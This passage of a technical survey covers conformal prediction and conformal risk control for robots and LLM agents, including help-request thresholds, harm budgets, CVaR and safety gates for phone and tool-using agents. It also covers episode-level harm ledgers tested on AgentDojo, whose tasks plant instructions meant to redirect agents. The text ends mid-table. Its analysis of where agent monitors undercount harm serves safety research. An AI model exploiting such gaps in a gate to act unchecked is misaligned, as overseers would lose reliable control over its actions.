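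Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, trained a small separate model to decide when such a robot should call for help. The model takes four measures of uncertainty for each token, including the token's probability and the entropy of the alternatives, and uses how they change over the string to estimate whether the robot needs help at that step. They trained one version on labels for every step, where an expert marked a step as needing help if the planned movement made no progress, and a second version only on whether each episode succeeded.

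The baseline reduces each step to a single number and uses a conformal threshold that should miss at most 20% of the steps where the robot needs help. The table gives results for four tasks in a toy kitchen, judged against the expert's labels.

| Method | Share of needed help requested | Share of requests that were needed | Steps judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 82% | 32% | 48% |
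| Conformal threshold on perplexity (average surprise per token) | 81% | 31% | 46% |
| INSIGHT, trained on step labels | 78% | 80% | 89% |
| INSIGHT, trained on episode outcomes | 19% | 85% | 76% |

The conformal thresholds met their guarantee, missing slightly less than 20% of the needed requests, but they raised many false alarms because the scores separated good steps from bad ones poorly, as with the blurred model at the start of this section. Karli and colleagues conclude that single-number thresholds are not competitive, but a builder could also calibrate a threshold on INSIGHT's output, which is a much better score. This should limit missed requests with far fewer false alarms, provided the calibration treats whole episodes as the exchangeable units.

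Even then, the guarantee would be weaker than KnowNo's. It would limit how often the robot fails to call for help, but the person who responds would have to work out what to do without a set containing the correct action. INSIGHT also needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with closed models or with robots that generate movements without tokens. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* avoids the problem by describing ten proposed movements in words to create a list of options.

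### When a low help rate is a fault

CoFineLLM's instructions, such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key", leave the robot little to ask about, so fewer questions are better. When an instruction is ambiguous, such as "put the Coke in the drawer" when there are two drawers, asking less isn't necessarily better, because a robot that acts without asking is guessing. The coverage guarantee allows a good deal of this.

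Suppose an instruction has m equally likely readings. A robot that guesses is wrong with probability (m−1)/m, so if it makes no other mistakes, it can guess in a share

ε × m/(m−1)

of all tasks and still meet its target. With ε = 15%, that is 30% of tasks for two readings and 20% for four. If every instruction has two readings, any robot with 85% coverage has to ask in at least 70% of tasks. Ren and colleagues' two-armed robot, which faced only ambiguous instructions, asked in 92%. Its high help rate was therefore mostly a property of the task, and a better language model could not have removed most of the questions.

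If ambiguous instructions are rarer, the robot may never ask about them. About one in seven of the office-kitchen instructions left open which drawer was meant, or a similar detail. A hypothetical model might work out everything else from the context with near certainty, but give 0.6 to the top drawer and 0.4 to the middle one, although people want each equally often. Of 400 calibration scenarios, about 343 would then have a nonconformity score near zero, 28 a score of 0.4 and 29 a score of 0.6. KnowNo's threshold for an 85% target was the 357th smallest score, which here is 0.4. The confidence cut-off is therefore 0.6, so only the top drawer passes and the robot does not ask.

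This robot never asks for help and has about 93% coverage, which is excellent by the usual measures, but it always chooses the top drawer and is wrong half the time when someone asks for "the drawer". If the model had given each drawer exactly 0.5, both would have been in the prediction set and the robot would have asked every time. With the biased model, the builder would have to require average coverage above about 93% before the robot asked about the drawers at all. Choosing the wrong drawer hardly matters, but if the choice were between a plastic bowl and a metal one, the same arithmetic would let the robot guess which to put in the microwave.

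Training a model to ask less can encourage this kind of bias. Suppose the cut-off is 0.4 and the penalty's weight λ is 0.3, one of the values *CoFineLLM* tested. A model that gives each drawer 0.5 has an average loss of about 0.723, including a penalty of 0.03 for keeping both drawers. A model that gives the top drawer 0.61 and the middle one 0.39 has no penalty and a slightly lower loss, about 0.718. The effect depends on the cut-off and the weight, and it may not occur in practice, but a builder who trains on ambiguous instructions should check for it.

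The problem won't show in the overall help rate, because unnecessary questions about clear instructions can offset missing questions about ambiguous ones. Liang and colleagues found that KnowNo had both faults. The builder can instead mark which test instructions are ambiguous and report a separate help rate for each group, which should be close to 100% for the ambiguous instructions and close to zero for the clear ones. The builder can also calibrate on sets that must contain every plausible reading, as in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, so that guessing a single reading of an ambiguous instruction counts as a miss.

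Even a question about the right instruction can come too late. In the sessions with missing information in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, against 11%. When the models did ask, their first question came on average 43% of the way through the task for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate test, agents were given the missing information at fixed points instead of having to ask for it. When the goal was unclear, agents that received an explanation 10% of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks. Agents that received it 70% of the way through did so on 39%, about the same as agents that never received it.

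## Limiting expected harm with conformal risk control

Coverage measures how often the robot's options include the correct one, but whether an action is correct doesn't determine whether it does damage.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The person asks for the Coke, and the robot brings it | The person asks for the metal bowl to go in the microwave, and the robot heats it |
| Incorrect | The person asks for the Coke, and the robot brings the Sprite | The person means the plastic bowl, and the robot heats the metal one |

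Coverage does not reflect the difference between the columns. Bringing the Sprite and heating the wrong bowl each count as one miss, while heating the metal bowl on request counts as a success. Suppose two robots each act wrongly in 40 of 400 tasks and correctly in the rest. If all of one robot's errors are bringing the wrong drink and all of the other's are heating a metal bowl, both still have 90% coverage.

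In conformal risk control, the builder gives each of these outcomes a loss, a number that is higher for worse outcomes, and calibration limits the expected loss instead of the miss rate.

### The threshold and the proof

The builder first needs a setting λ that makes the robot more cautious as it rises. For example, the robot might act on its favourite option if its confidence in that option is above λ, and ask otherwise. Each calibration scenario i then has a loss Lᵢ(λ), which is the harm the favourite option would do if the robot acts at this setting, and zero if the robot asks. Raising λ can only turn actions into questions, so the loss never rises with λ. The loss also needs an upper limit B, the worst harm on the builder's scale. For a risk budget α, the largest expected loss the builder will allow, the robot uses

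λ̂ = the smallest λ for which (L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n+1) ≤ α.

The extra B stands for the loss in the new scenario. That loss isn't known yet, so the formula uses the largest possible value. If no setting qualifies, the robot always asks for help.

Angelopoulos and colleagues state that if the n calibration scenarios and the new one are exchangeable, the expected loss in the new scenario is at most α. Like marginal coverage, this guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and new scenarios.

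*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the proof into two steps. The first step assumes that the builder already knows the new scenario's loss and can choose λ*, the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n+1 scenarios is at most α. The order of the scenarios doesn't affect λ*, so by exchangeability every scenario has the same expected loss at λ*, and that loss is at most α. The second step compares λ* with λ̂. Because B is at least as large as the new scenario's loss, the formula above is at least as strict as the condition that defines λ*, so λ̂ is at least λ*. The loss never rises with λ, so the new scenario's loss at λ̂ is no higher than at λ*, and its expected loss is also at most α.

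The second step fails if more caution can increase the loss, as it can under KnowNo's rule of acting only on singletons. Suppose the person means the plastic bowl, but the model gives the metal bowl 0.5 and the plastic one 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.6, neither passes and the robot asks. Lowering the cut-off to 0.45 should make the robot more cautious, but now only the metal bowl passes and the robot heats it. At 0.3, both pass and the robot asks again. The rule based on the model's confidence in its top option avoids this problem.

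In simulations with losses that rise and fall, Prinster and colleagues found that the standard method exceeded its risk budget. Their version starts from the most cautious setting, moves towards less cautious ones, and stops before the average loss first exceeds the budget. It has a finite-sample guarantee, but the proof relies on smooth losses and on a threshold that changes little when one calibration case changes. Losses may not be smooth when harm can jump from nothing to a fire.

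Ordinary coverage is a special case. Let the loss be 1 when the prediction set lacks the correct option and 0 otherwise, so that B is 1 and the risk budget is ε. The formula then requires

(number of misses + 1)/(n+1) ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.1 and the 19 scenarios from the first worked example, conformal risk control allows one miss, so the sets must contain the correct option in at least 18 scenarios. The threshold is therefore the 18th smallest score, the same as in the original recipe.

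### Spills and fires

Suppose a builder assigns a loss of 1 to a spill and 100 to a fire, and labels 400 scenarios. The table shows invented results at five settings.

| Robot acts if its confidence is above | Tasks without a question | Spills | Fires | Total loss | (Total loss + 100)/401 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 310 | 24 | 3 | 324 | 1.06 |
| 0.7 | 260 | 15 | 2 | 215 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 220 | 9 | 1 | 109 | 0.52 |
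| 0.9 | 150 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.26 |
| Always asks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

With a risk budget of 0.5 units per task, the robot acts only when its confidence is above 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 narrowly fails, although its average loss on the calibration set was 0.27 units.

A budget of 0.5 units allows one fire in every 200 tasks if nothing else goes wrong, or one every ten days for a robot that does 20 tasks a day.

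Unlike coverage, this loss can account for harm caused by a correct action. A labeller can assign a loss of 100 to heating the metal bowl even when the person asked for it. However, the labeller has to judge what would have happened, because starting real fires to collect data would be dangerous. Heating a plastic bowl with a metal spoon hidden in it still gets a loss of zero if nobody notices the spoon.

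The example also assumes that asking a question always prevents the harm. Someone who has asked the robot to heat the metal bowl will probably say yes when it asks whether they mean the metal bowl. To prevent the harm, the robot would have to warn them or refuse. If it does neither, the builder has to count the harm from actions that people approve, and even a robot that always asks may then exceed its limit on expected harm.

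*NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) also gives zero loss to a system that declines to act. A language model translates a written instruction for a vehicle into formal logic several times, and the program ranks the distinct translations by how often they appear. It then tries to build a controller (the software that steers the vehicle) that satisfies all of the top k translations. If these translations differ on whether "avoid the red zone" applies to the whole trip or only to the second half, a controller that satisfies both is correct whichever was intended.

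Increasing k makes the program more cautious, but eventually no controller can satisfy every translation, and the program declines. Once it declines at one value of k, it also declines at every larger value, which keeps the loss from rising again. Calibration chooses k so that the probability of issuing a controller that violates the person's intention is at most α. That probability covers all instructions, including those the program declines, so if it declines often, the violation rate among the controllers it issues can be much higher than α.

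### How many cases a small budget needs

In the last row of the spills table, the robot does no harm at all, but the formula still gives 100/401, or about 0.25 units. This comes entirely from the allowance for the new scenario. With 400 scenarios and a worst loss of 100, no smaller budget can be certified for a robot that ever acts alone. In general, the builder needs

n ≥ B/α − 1,

and more if the calibration set contains any harm.

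Suppose the loss is 1 for any harmful action and 0 otherwise, and the owner will accept one harmful action in 10,000 tasks. If the robot takes m harmful actions in the calibration scenarios at the chosen setting, the formula requires

(m+1)/(n+1) ≤ 1/10,000, or n ≥ 10,000(m+1) − 1.

Calibration takes 9,999 scenarios with no harmful action, or 19,999 with one. With only 9,999, the threshold has to be high enough to exclude every harmful choice in the calibration set. If the model was even once 99% confident in heating a metal bowl, the robot will have to ask whenever its confidence is 99% or lower.

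Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, prove a result which implies that a better formula can't remove this floor. Take any n+1 cases, treat each in turn as the new case with the other n as the calibration set, and add up the n+1 losses. They prove that a rule that has no random element and ignores the order of the calibration cases is valid for every exchangeable distribution exactly when this total never exceeds (n+1)α.

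With 400 scenarios and a budget of 1 in 10,000, total harm may be at most 0.04, so a single harmful action would exceed the limit. A valid rule must therefore choose a setting at which no conceivable case leads to harm, which means that a robot that might be confidently wrong about anything must always ask for help.

A randomized rule could meet the budget, but it would not be useful. The builder could calibrate for a harm rate of 1 in 401, use the resulting threshold in a random 4% of tasks, and have the robot ask for help in all the others. The expected harm rate would be just below 1 in 10,000, but the robot would ask in at least 96% of tasks, however clear the instructions were.

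### Lowering the worst case

The floor does fall if the worst possible loss is smaller at the cautious settings. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single bound B with a bound B(λ) that can vary by setting. The proof still works as long as B(λ) is never below the real loss and never increases as the settings become more cautious.

A kitchen robot could use this by adding a more cautious setting to the spills table, where it acts when its confidence is above 0.9 but always asks before using heat. If its other actions can't start a fire, the worst loss at this setting is one spill. If the robot spills something in three of the 400 scenarios, the formula gives (3+1)/401, or just under 0.01 units. When any action might start a fire, the result can't be lower than 0.25 units.

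This large gain depends on the robot being unable to start a fire at that setting, which calibration doesn't test. A robot that puts a tea towel on a stove someone left on can start a fire without using heat in any way the builder anticipated. The builder has to establish the bound by other means, such as a physical lock on the stove and microwave.

Bai and Ramdas improve on this threshold-dependent bound. The n+1 losses in their result usually total less than the limit of (n+1)α, so part of the budget goes unused. Their method computes the unused part for each possible new case, divides it equally among the n+1 positions, and moves to a less cautious setting if the extra loss fits within that share. They call this step recertification, and a builder can repeat it. The result is never more cautious than standard conformal risk control, whatever the calibration data.

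In a test on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, with 50 calibration images and a risk budget of 15%, standard conformal risk control had an average risk of 14.21% and kept an average of 10.77 labels per image. Repeated recertification raised the risk to 14.95% and reduced the number of labels to 8.92. The gain would probably be smaller with more calibration data, because the allowance for the new case would take up less of the budget. Repeated recertification needs much more computation, since each round recalibrates for every possible new case.

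Another way to lose less performance under a strict budget is to train the model with calibration in mind. Yeh and colleagues split each small batch of training data in two. The program sets the threshold on one half, measures performance at that threshold on the other, and adjusts the model to improve that performance. The threshold often equals the model's score on one calibration example, so the program can compute how a small change to the model would move the threshold. After training, the builder calibrates again on fresh data.

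One test was to find growths in images of the gut, where the loss was the share of diseased pixels the model missed. Standard calibration kept this loss within budget, but with a 1% budget the model wrongly flagged up to 80% of the healthy pixels. The new training also kept the loss within budget, and it reduced false alarms by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the budget. For a robot, the false alarms would be unnecessary questions. CoFineLLM trains a planner to ask less at a given coverage target, and the new training could in principle do the same for a given harm budget.

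### Whether the expected loss is the right thing to limit

If a spill has a weight of 1 and a fire has a weight of 100, a hundred spills count the same as one fire. The table compares two robots with the same expected loss.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a spill | 4% | 14% |
| Tasks with a fire | 0.1% | 0% |
| Expected loss | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Loss at the 95th percentile | 0 | 1 |
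| Average loss in the worst 5% of tasks | 2.8 | 1 |

Most owners would probably prefer robot B, which makes more mess but never starts a fire. A builder who agrees can raise the weight for fires, but somebody has to choose that weight, and the choice affects what the robot does. In the earlier example with 400 scenarios and a budget of 0.5 units, suppose the builder halves the loss for a fire to 50. The total loss at the 0.7 setting falls to 115, and (115+50)/401 is about 0.41, which is within the budget. The arithmetic is equally valid with either weight, but with the lower one the robot may act above 0.7 confidence, even though it started two fires in the calibration scenarios at that setting.

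The cap on the loss is a value judgement too. With a cap of 100, a scorched microwave and a fire that kills someone count the same. Raising the cap to 10,000 lets the fire count for more, but it also raises the lowest expected loss that 400 calibration scenarios can guarantee from 0.25 units to about 25.

One partial solution is to give each kind of harm its own budget. The builder then doesn't have to decide how many spills equal a fire, but someone still has to decide how many fires are acceptable. The builder calibrates once for spills and once for fires, then uses the more cautious of the two settings. Both guarantees hold because extra caution never increases either loss. With budgets of 5% for spills and 0.4% for fires, the 0.8 setting passes for spills, at 10/401 or 2.5%, but fails for fires, at 2/401 or 0.5%. The 0.9 setting passes for both.

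*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that expected loss is unsuitable for measuring the risk of rare, very bad outputs, and that percentiles often underestimate this risk because they don't account for how bad the cases beyond the percentile are. The two robots illustrate the problem with percentiles. Robot A, which starts fires, does no harm in 95.9% of tasks, so its 95th-percentile loss is zero and it looks safer than the other robot by this measure.

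A common alternative is the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which is the average loss in the worst cases. For the worst share 1−δ of cases, it equals

CVaR = the minimum over t of t + E[max(L−t, 0)]/(1−δ).

Yeh and colleagues use conformal risk control to limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst 1−δ fraction of cases. They choose a value t on separate data, replace each loss L with t + max(L−t, 0)/(1−δ), change the worst-case bound in the same way, and then calibrate as usual.

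They tested this on a simulated battery that buys and sells electricity, where λ scales down the planned trades. The losses stayed within the tail-risk budget, and training with calibration in mind raised average profit by 7.2% to 22.6% compared with calibration alone. But they took their bound on the worst loss from the training and validation data. A worse price swing than any in that data could cause a loss above the bound, and the proof would then no longer apply.

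The two robots have CVaRs of 2.8 and 1, which ranks them as most owners would. CVaR helps less when all harm is rare. If fewer than 5% of tasks involve any harm, the worst 5% contain all of it, so CVaR at this level is 20 times the expected loss and ranks robots in the same order, with the same exchange rate between spills and fires. To put more weight on fires, the builder would have to average over a much smaller share of tasks than the worst 5%, which takes more data. Even at 5%, the lowest CVaR that can be certified with 400 scenarios and a worst loss of 100 is about 5 units, which is above both robots' true values.

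### Limiting the chance of a bad threshold

The guarantee from conformal risk control also holds on average over calibration sets, so an unlucky builder can get a threshold that is too lenient. Suppose that at some setting a robot's true rate of harmful actions is 2 in 10,000. A calibration set of 9,999 scenarios has about a 14% chance of containing no harmful actions, in which case the setting passes calibration for a harm budget of 1 in 10,000.

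Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a guarantee that limits this chance directly. If R(λ) is the expected loss over new cases at setting λ, then

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1−δ,

where the probability is over calibration sets and the builder chooses δ.

As with the abstention thresholds earlier, the builder tests settings from a list chosen in advance, and either corrects for the number of tests or tests in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. Each test gives a p-value, which is small when calibration losses this low would be unlikely if R(λ) were above α. The builder can use any setting that passes, including the one that leads to the fewest questions.

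This kind of test does not require losses to fall as caution rises, so a builder can apply it to KnowNo's singleton rule. Conformal language modeling, described earlier, used the same kind of test for its three thresholds.

This approach requires more data. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and all n calibration losses are zero, the p-value is (1−α)ⁿ. For a budget of 1 in 10,000 and δ = 5%, a setting needs about 30,000 harmless scenarios to pass, three times as many as conformal risk control requires. In the example with spills and fires, a budget of 0.5 units out of 100 corresponds to α = 0.005. Even with no harm in 400 scenarios, the p-value would be 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 13%, so no setting could pass at δ = 5%. The builder would need at least 598 scenarios.

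The stronger guarantee is most useful to a manufacturer who uses one threshold for robots in many kitchens, but it still limits only the average loss over new cases. Robots A and B each have an expected loss of 0.14 units, so given enough data, both would pass with a budget of 0.15 units.

### Using the stakes to choose an action

A robot can also consider harm when it chooses what to do with a prediction set. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, assume that each action has a known utility for each possible truth. Their rule is to choose the action whose lowest utility across the set is highest. They show that, when the miss rate is below 50%, no other rule does better against the least favourable distribution with the stated coverage.

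Suppose a robot has two tasks, with these utilities:

| Action | If the likelier possibility is true | If the other possibility is true |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the Coke, when the person might want the Sprite | 100 | 85 |
| Bring a nut bar, when the person might have a nut allergy | 100 | 0 |
| Ask first, in either task | 80 | 80 |

If both possibilities are in the set, the robot brings the Coke without asking, because the worst outcome is 85, which is higher than the 80 for asking. It asks about the nut bar, because the worst outcome is 0. KnowNo would ask both times, since coverage alone does not distinguish a wrong drink from a dangerous snack.

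The rule also gives a guarantee for each task. If the set contains the truth, the robot's utility is at least the worst value within the set, so this lower bound holds with probability at least 1−α. Kiyani and colleagues prove that an agent seeking the highest average lower bound can do as well with well-designed prediction sets as with full probabilities. Their algorithm, risk-averse calibration, builds these sets from any model's probabilities and keeps the coverage guarantee. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, it achieved higher utility than other methods at the same level of safety.

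Here α is the share of cases in which the utility may fall below the guaranteed figure. The guarantee doesn't limit how far it falls, which can lead to a perverse choice. Suppose the two tasks are equally common, each less likely possibility has a 5% chance of being true, and α is 2.5%. The robot can then ignore the less likely possibility in one of the two tasks. Ignoring the Sprite raises the guaranteed utility for that task from 85 to 100, while ignoring the allergy raises it from 80 to 100 for the other. The method maximises the average guaranteed utility, so it ignores the allergy. The robot brings nut bars without asking, and for the soda it checks only that the wrong one would be tolerable.

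Making the allergic reaction a million times worse would not change this choice, because the calculation leaves out the utility of ignored possibilities. Kiyani and colleagues note that their results extend to separate guarantees for named groups. A builder could therefore require 97.5% coverage within food requests alone, which would make the robot ask about the allergy.

### Covering unsafe states

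All these methods start from the robot's options and limit how often those options go wrong. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) instead constructs a region that should contain most of the unsafe states a robot will reach. A state is a description of the robot's situation, such as its position and speed or a camera image.

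A person watches the robot, usually in simulation, and stops it whenever it becomes unsafe. The program records the N states at which this happened and measures the distance from each one to its nearest neighbour among the others. The radius r is the k-th smallest of these distances, with k = ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉ as usual. The suspected unsafe region is every state within r of a recorded unsafe state, and the robot gives a warning when it enters this region.

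Feldman and colleagues prove that if a new run becomes unsafe, the probability that the robot gave no warning is at most ε. This miss rate counts only runs that become unsafe, so easy, safe runs can't lower it. If a fraction β of runs become unsafe, then at most a fraction εβ of all runs become unsafe without warning.

Twenty-five recorded stops are enough for a miss rate of 1/26, or about 4%, but collecting them takes many runs when danger is rare. If a person watches P runs and stops N of them, β is about N/P and the miss rate ε can be no smaller than 1/(N+1), so the lowest possible limit on unwarned danger is close to 1/P when N is large. A limit of 1 in 10,000 again takes roughly 10,000 runs, although watching for danger is easier than labelling the correct option at every step.

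The method doesn't limit false alarms, so a region that included every state would have no misses but would always trigger a warning. Feldman and colleagues reduced false alarms by also using the safe runs, counting a state as suspicious if it is much closer to an unsafe state than to any safe one. In one test, a simulated drone flew towards a goal past obstacles that its planner didn't know about, and crashed in 52% of flights. With 25 recorded crashes and ε = 20%, the warnings came early enough to prevent every crash in 50 test flights, but many flights ended in a warning instead of reaching the goal. In another test, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights through a gate and stopped 45 of them. Warnings based on camera images then had an average miss rate below ε.

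If the planner avoids the region altogether, the robot makes different errors, so the guarantee no longer applies. The new errors all occur outside the region, because the robot no longer enters it. When Feldman and colleagues tried this, the drone still crashed in 32% of flights, mostly at the corners of obstacles.

Crashes fell to 14% when the drone kept its original planner until that planner's route was about to enter the region, then steered towards an earlier safe flight. With ε = 10%, the limit on unwarned crashes was about 5%, but this doesn't cover crashes after a warning, which can still happen if the backup manoeuvre fails.

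## Counting harm per action, per executed action or per episode

Conformal risk control limits the expected loss per case, so the builder has to decide what counts as a case. Suppose an agent operates a phone for its owner over 1,000 episodes and proposes ten actions in each. A safety gate lets 20% of the proposals run and passes the rest to the owner. Of the 2,000 actions that run, 100 cause harm, for example by sending a payment to the wrong person.

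| Harm counted per | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 100/10,000 | 1% |
| Executed action | 100/2,000 | 5% |
| Episode | Between 10/1,000 and 100/1,000 | 1% to 10% |

The episode rate depends on how the harmful actions cluster. It is 10% if each falls in a different episode, and 1% if ten episodes contain ten harmful actions each. All three rows describe the same gate, so its maker could truthfully report a harm rate of 1% or 5%.

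### Harm among proposed and executed actions

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, give names to the rates in the top two rows. Let ψ be 1 if the system acts and 0 if it abstains, and let L be the loss from acting. Then

marginal deployment risk = E[Lψ],
selective deployment risk = E[total loss from the cases acted on / number of cases acted on].

The method in the previous section bounds the marginal risk over all proposals, because its loss is zero whenever the robot asks. The harm rate among executed actions can be much higher, as with the error rate among singletons. If α is 1%, it can reach 5% when the robot executes 20% of proposals, and 100% when it executes only 1%.

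Bai and Jin point out that a system can meet a limit α on marginal risk by acting on a few comparatively risky cases. They recommend marginal risk for someone with a fixed total budget, because the limit keeps the expected total loss over m cases to at most αm, regardless of how many the system acts on. An owner deciding whether to check what the agent has just done needs the rate of harm among executed actions.

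Their method can control either risk. For each new case, it uses the calibration data to compute a non-negative number e, called an e-value, such that the expected value of Le is at most 1. If the system acts only when e is at least 1/α, then αe is at least 1 whenever it acts, so the loss it incurs is at most αLe, which has an expected value of at most α.

For the selective risk, the system processes a batch of m cases together. It acts on the largest group in which every case has an e-value of at least m/(αR), where R is the size of the group. For each case in the group, 1/R is at most αe/m, so the average loss in the group is at most α/m times the sum of L × e over the batch. The expected value of this bound is again at most α.

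A batch contributes zero to the selective risk if the system acts on none of its cases. In a batch of one, the two risks are therefore identical, and so are the two rules. A household robot that decides on each request as it arrives would gain nothing from the selective version. Bai and Jin note that, as the batch grows, the selective risk approaches the risk given that the system acts.

For single decisions, a builder can instead use the kind of binomial test described earlier for accepted answers, which Angelopoulos and colleagues apply to image classification. Because a gate could satisfy the resulting limit by hardly ever acting, *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) adds a required acceptance rate. It uses one threshold to choose which cases to accept and another to set the size of the prediction set in those cases.

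### A gate for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate to agents that operate phones. An existing agent looks at the screen and proposes a tap, a swipe or some text. A model called the Guardian then estimates the risk of that action, so "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer" can get different scores on the same screen. If the score is at or below a calibrated threshold, the action runs. Otherwise, a second model, the Diagnostician, chooses whether to abort, ask the owner to confirm, or have the agent reconsider. Both models treat the owner's original request as fixed and the text on the screen only as evidence.

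CORA's loss is 1 if an action is harmful and the gate lets it run, and 0 otherwise. The budget α therefore limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. If the gate lets 20% of proposals run, then at α = 0.01 up to 5% of the executed actions could be harmful. Feng and colleagues write that this α ensures that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", which doesn't follow if "autonomous actions" means the ones that the agent carries out without asking.

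The harm rates per step and per executed step differ little when the gate lets most actions run. In a test on 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% budget, CORA ran 89.95% of the proposals. Harmful executed actions made up 2.42% of all steps, or about 2.7% of executed steps.

A comparison of different Diagnosticians used the same threshold and number of steps, but there CORA ran 93.30% of the actions and the harm rate was 5.67%, above the budget. The most likely reason is that the Diagnostician let some actions run after the Guardian had rejected them. If so, the percentages imply that it released 36 more actions, 35 of them harmful. The calibration formula gives every rejected action a loss of zero, so its guarantee does not cover actions that run after a rejection.

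The main test used 150 tasks in 29 phone apps. People wrote each task so that it could involve a harmful step. The table compares CORA with the phone agent AutoGLM running without a gate.

| Measure | AutoGLM | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful executed steps, as a share of all steps | 3.58% | 4.37% |
| Harmful executed steps, as a share of executed steps | 6.42% | 5.34% |
| "Goal achievement rate" | 44.4% | 79.8% |

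CORA looks worse than the ungated agent when the denominator is all steps, and better when it is executed steps. The paper's appendix defines the third measure as the share of steps that the agent executed, although the results can look as if CORA completed far more tasks. CORA's 79.8% is therefore the share of actions it let run, and does not measure how often it reached the owner's goal.

Some of the published figures also contradict these definitions. An agent without a gate should execute 100% of its steps, but AutoGLM's figure is 44.4%. Harm as a share of executed steps can't be lower than harm as a share of all steps, but it is for three of the other systems tested. The comparison between CORA and AutoGLM is therefore hard to interpret on any of the three measures. In a separate test of 20 harmless tasks, AutoGLM completed six without CORA and eight with it, but the sample is too small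 to show a reliable difference.

Feng and colleagues also combined the 150 tasks with 150 harmless ones, weighting both halves equally. CORA's harm rate over all steps fell from 4.37% to 2.19%, and AutoGLM's also halved, although CORA had prevented no additional harmful actions. A harm rate per step therefore depends heavily on how many harmless steps the test includes.

None of these results test the conformal guarantee, which requires the test tasks to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. The 150 tasks are not exchangeable with them, because people wrote and labelled the tasks independently of the calibration data, so the budget does not bound the 4.37% rate.

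The labels can also miss harm that builds up over several steps, because labellers judged each action using only the owner's goal, the current screen and the action itself. This restriction was meant to keep later events from influencing the label, and it suits a gate that must decide before the action runs. For example, a kitchen robot might leave a metal spoon in a plastic bowl at step 3, cover the bowl at step 5 and microwave it at step 9. A labeller who sees only the covered plastic bowl going into the microwave would label that step safe.

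### Counting whole episodes

Calibrating on whole episodes avoids this problem if the loss covers everything that happened. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate on complete runs of agents that look up documents and call software tools. A run counts as a failure if any step failed, even if the final answer looks right. Among the runs that the system accepts,

P(accepted and failed) = P(accepted and final answer wrong) + P(accepted and final answer right, but an earlier step failed).

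A gate calibrated only on final answers limits wrong answers but not failures in earlier steps, so a robot might serve the right breakfast but leave the stove on.

Opoku and Banahene also show that the risk for a whole run is at least the largest risk at any step and, by the union bound, at most the sum of the step risks. A builder who can calibrate only on steps could use this upper limit, but would have to keep the average risk per proposed step to at most 0.25% to ensure that at most 5% of 20-step episodes involve harm. Opoku and Banahene's own loss counts accepted failures as a share of all runs, so if the system accepts 20% of runs, a 1% limit on that loss allows 5% of the accepted runs to fail.

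Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) prove in *G-CARB* that dividing the number of harmful steps by the total number of steps can hide most of the harm in long episodes. Suppose every episode has 20 steps, and in a fifth of the episodes the last step is harmful. The share of harmful steps is 5% in those episodes and zero in the others, so it averages 1%, even though 20% of episodes end in harm.

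With 400 calibration episodes and a 5% budget, calibrating on the step rate would let all these actions run. The 80 harmful episodes each have a loss of 0.05, so the total is 4 and the formula gives (4+1)/401, or about 1.2%. If each harmful episode has a loss of 1 instead, the formula gives (80+1)/401, or about 20%, which is over the budget, so the gate has to become stricter.

Yu and colleagues' method, CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget), uses one loss for the whole episode. A scoring program rates each proposed action before it runs. The agent continues until a score exceeds the threshold, then hands control to a person or a sandbox. The harm ledger covers every action that ran before the stop. The loss is 1 if the ledger contains any harmful event, even if the agent later repairs the damage. A more lenient threshold never shortens the run, so it never lowers the loss, as conformal risk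 control requires.

To calibrate, the builder records episodes without a gate and works out where each threshold would have stopped the agent. If the harmful action is at step 9, a threshold that would have stopped the agent at step 7 has a loss of 0, and one that would have stopped it at step 12 has a loss of 1. This replay is accurate only if the gate does nothing before it stops the agent. A gate that issues warnings or asks the agent to try again would change what the agent does next, so the builder would have to record new episodes with that gate in place.

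The gate also needs enough evidence to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Suppose an agent copies a field from a private certificate into a note, then emails the note outside the organisation. A scorer given only the email can't distinguish it from a harmless one. If 20% of such emails are harmful and the budget is 5%, the gate can let through at most a quarter of the emails, since 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, so it has to block at least 75% of the harmless ones.

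Showing the scorer the whole history can also make a harmless email look risky, because the history may include unrelated private records. G-CARB gives the scorer only the earlier records connected to the proposed action, such as the certificate and the note. The ledger still covers everything the agent did.

Yu and colleagues tested these methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do ordinary office tasks while some of the material they read contains instructions meant to redirect them. They replayed 984 recorded episodes from each of two 14-billion-parameter language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They randomly split the episodes into equal calibration and test sets 200 times. Without a gate, 13.3% of Qwen2.5's episodes and 22.5% of Qwen3's contained a harmful event.

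| Model and budget | Harmful-step rate, calibrated on steps | Episodes with harm, calibrated on steps | Episodes with harm, calibrated on the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
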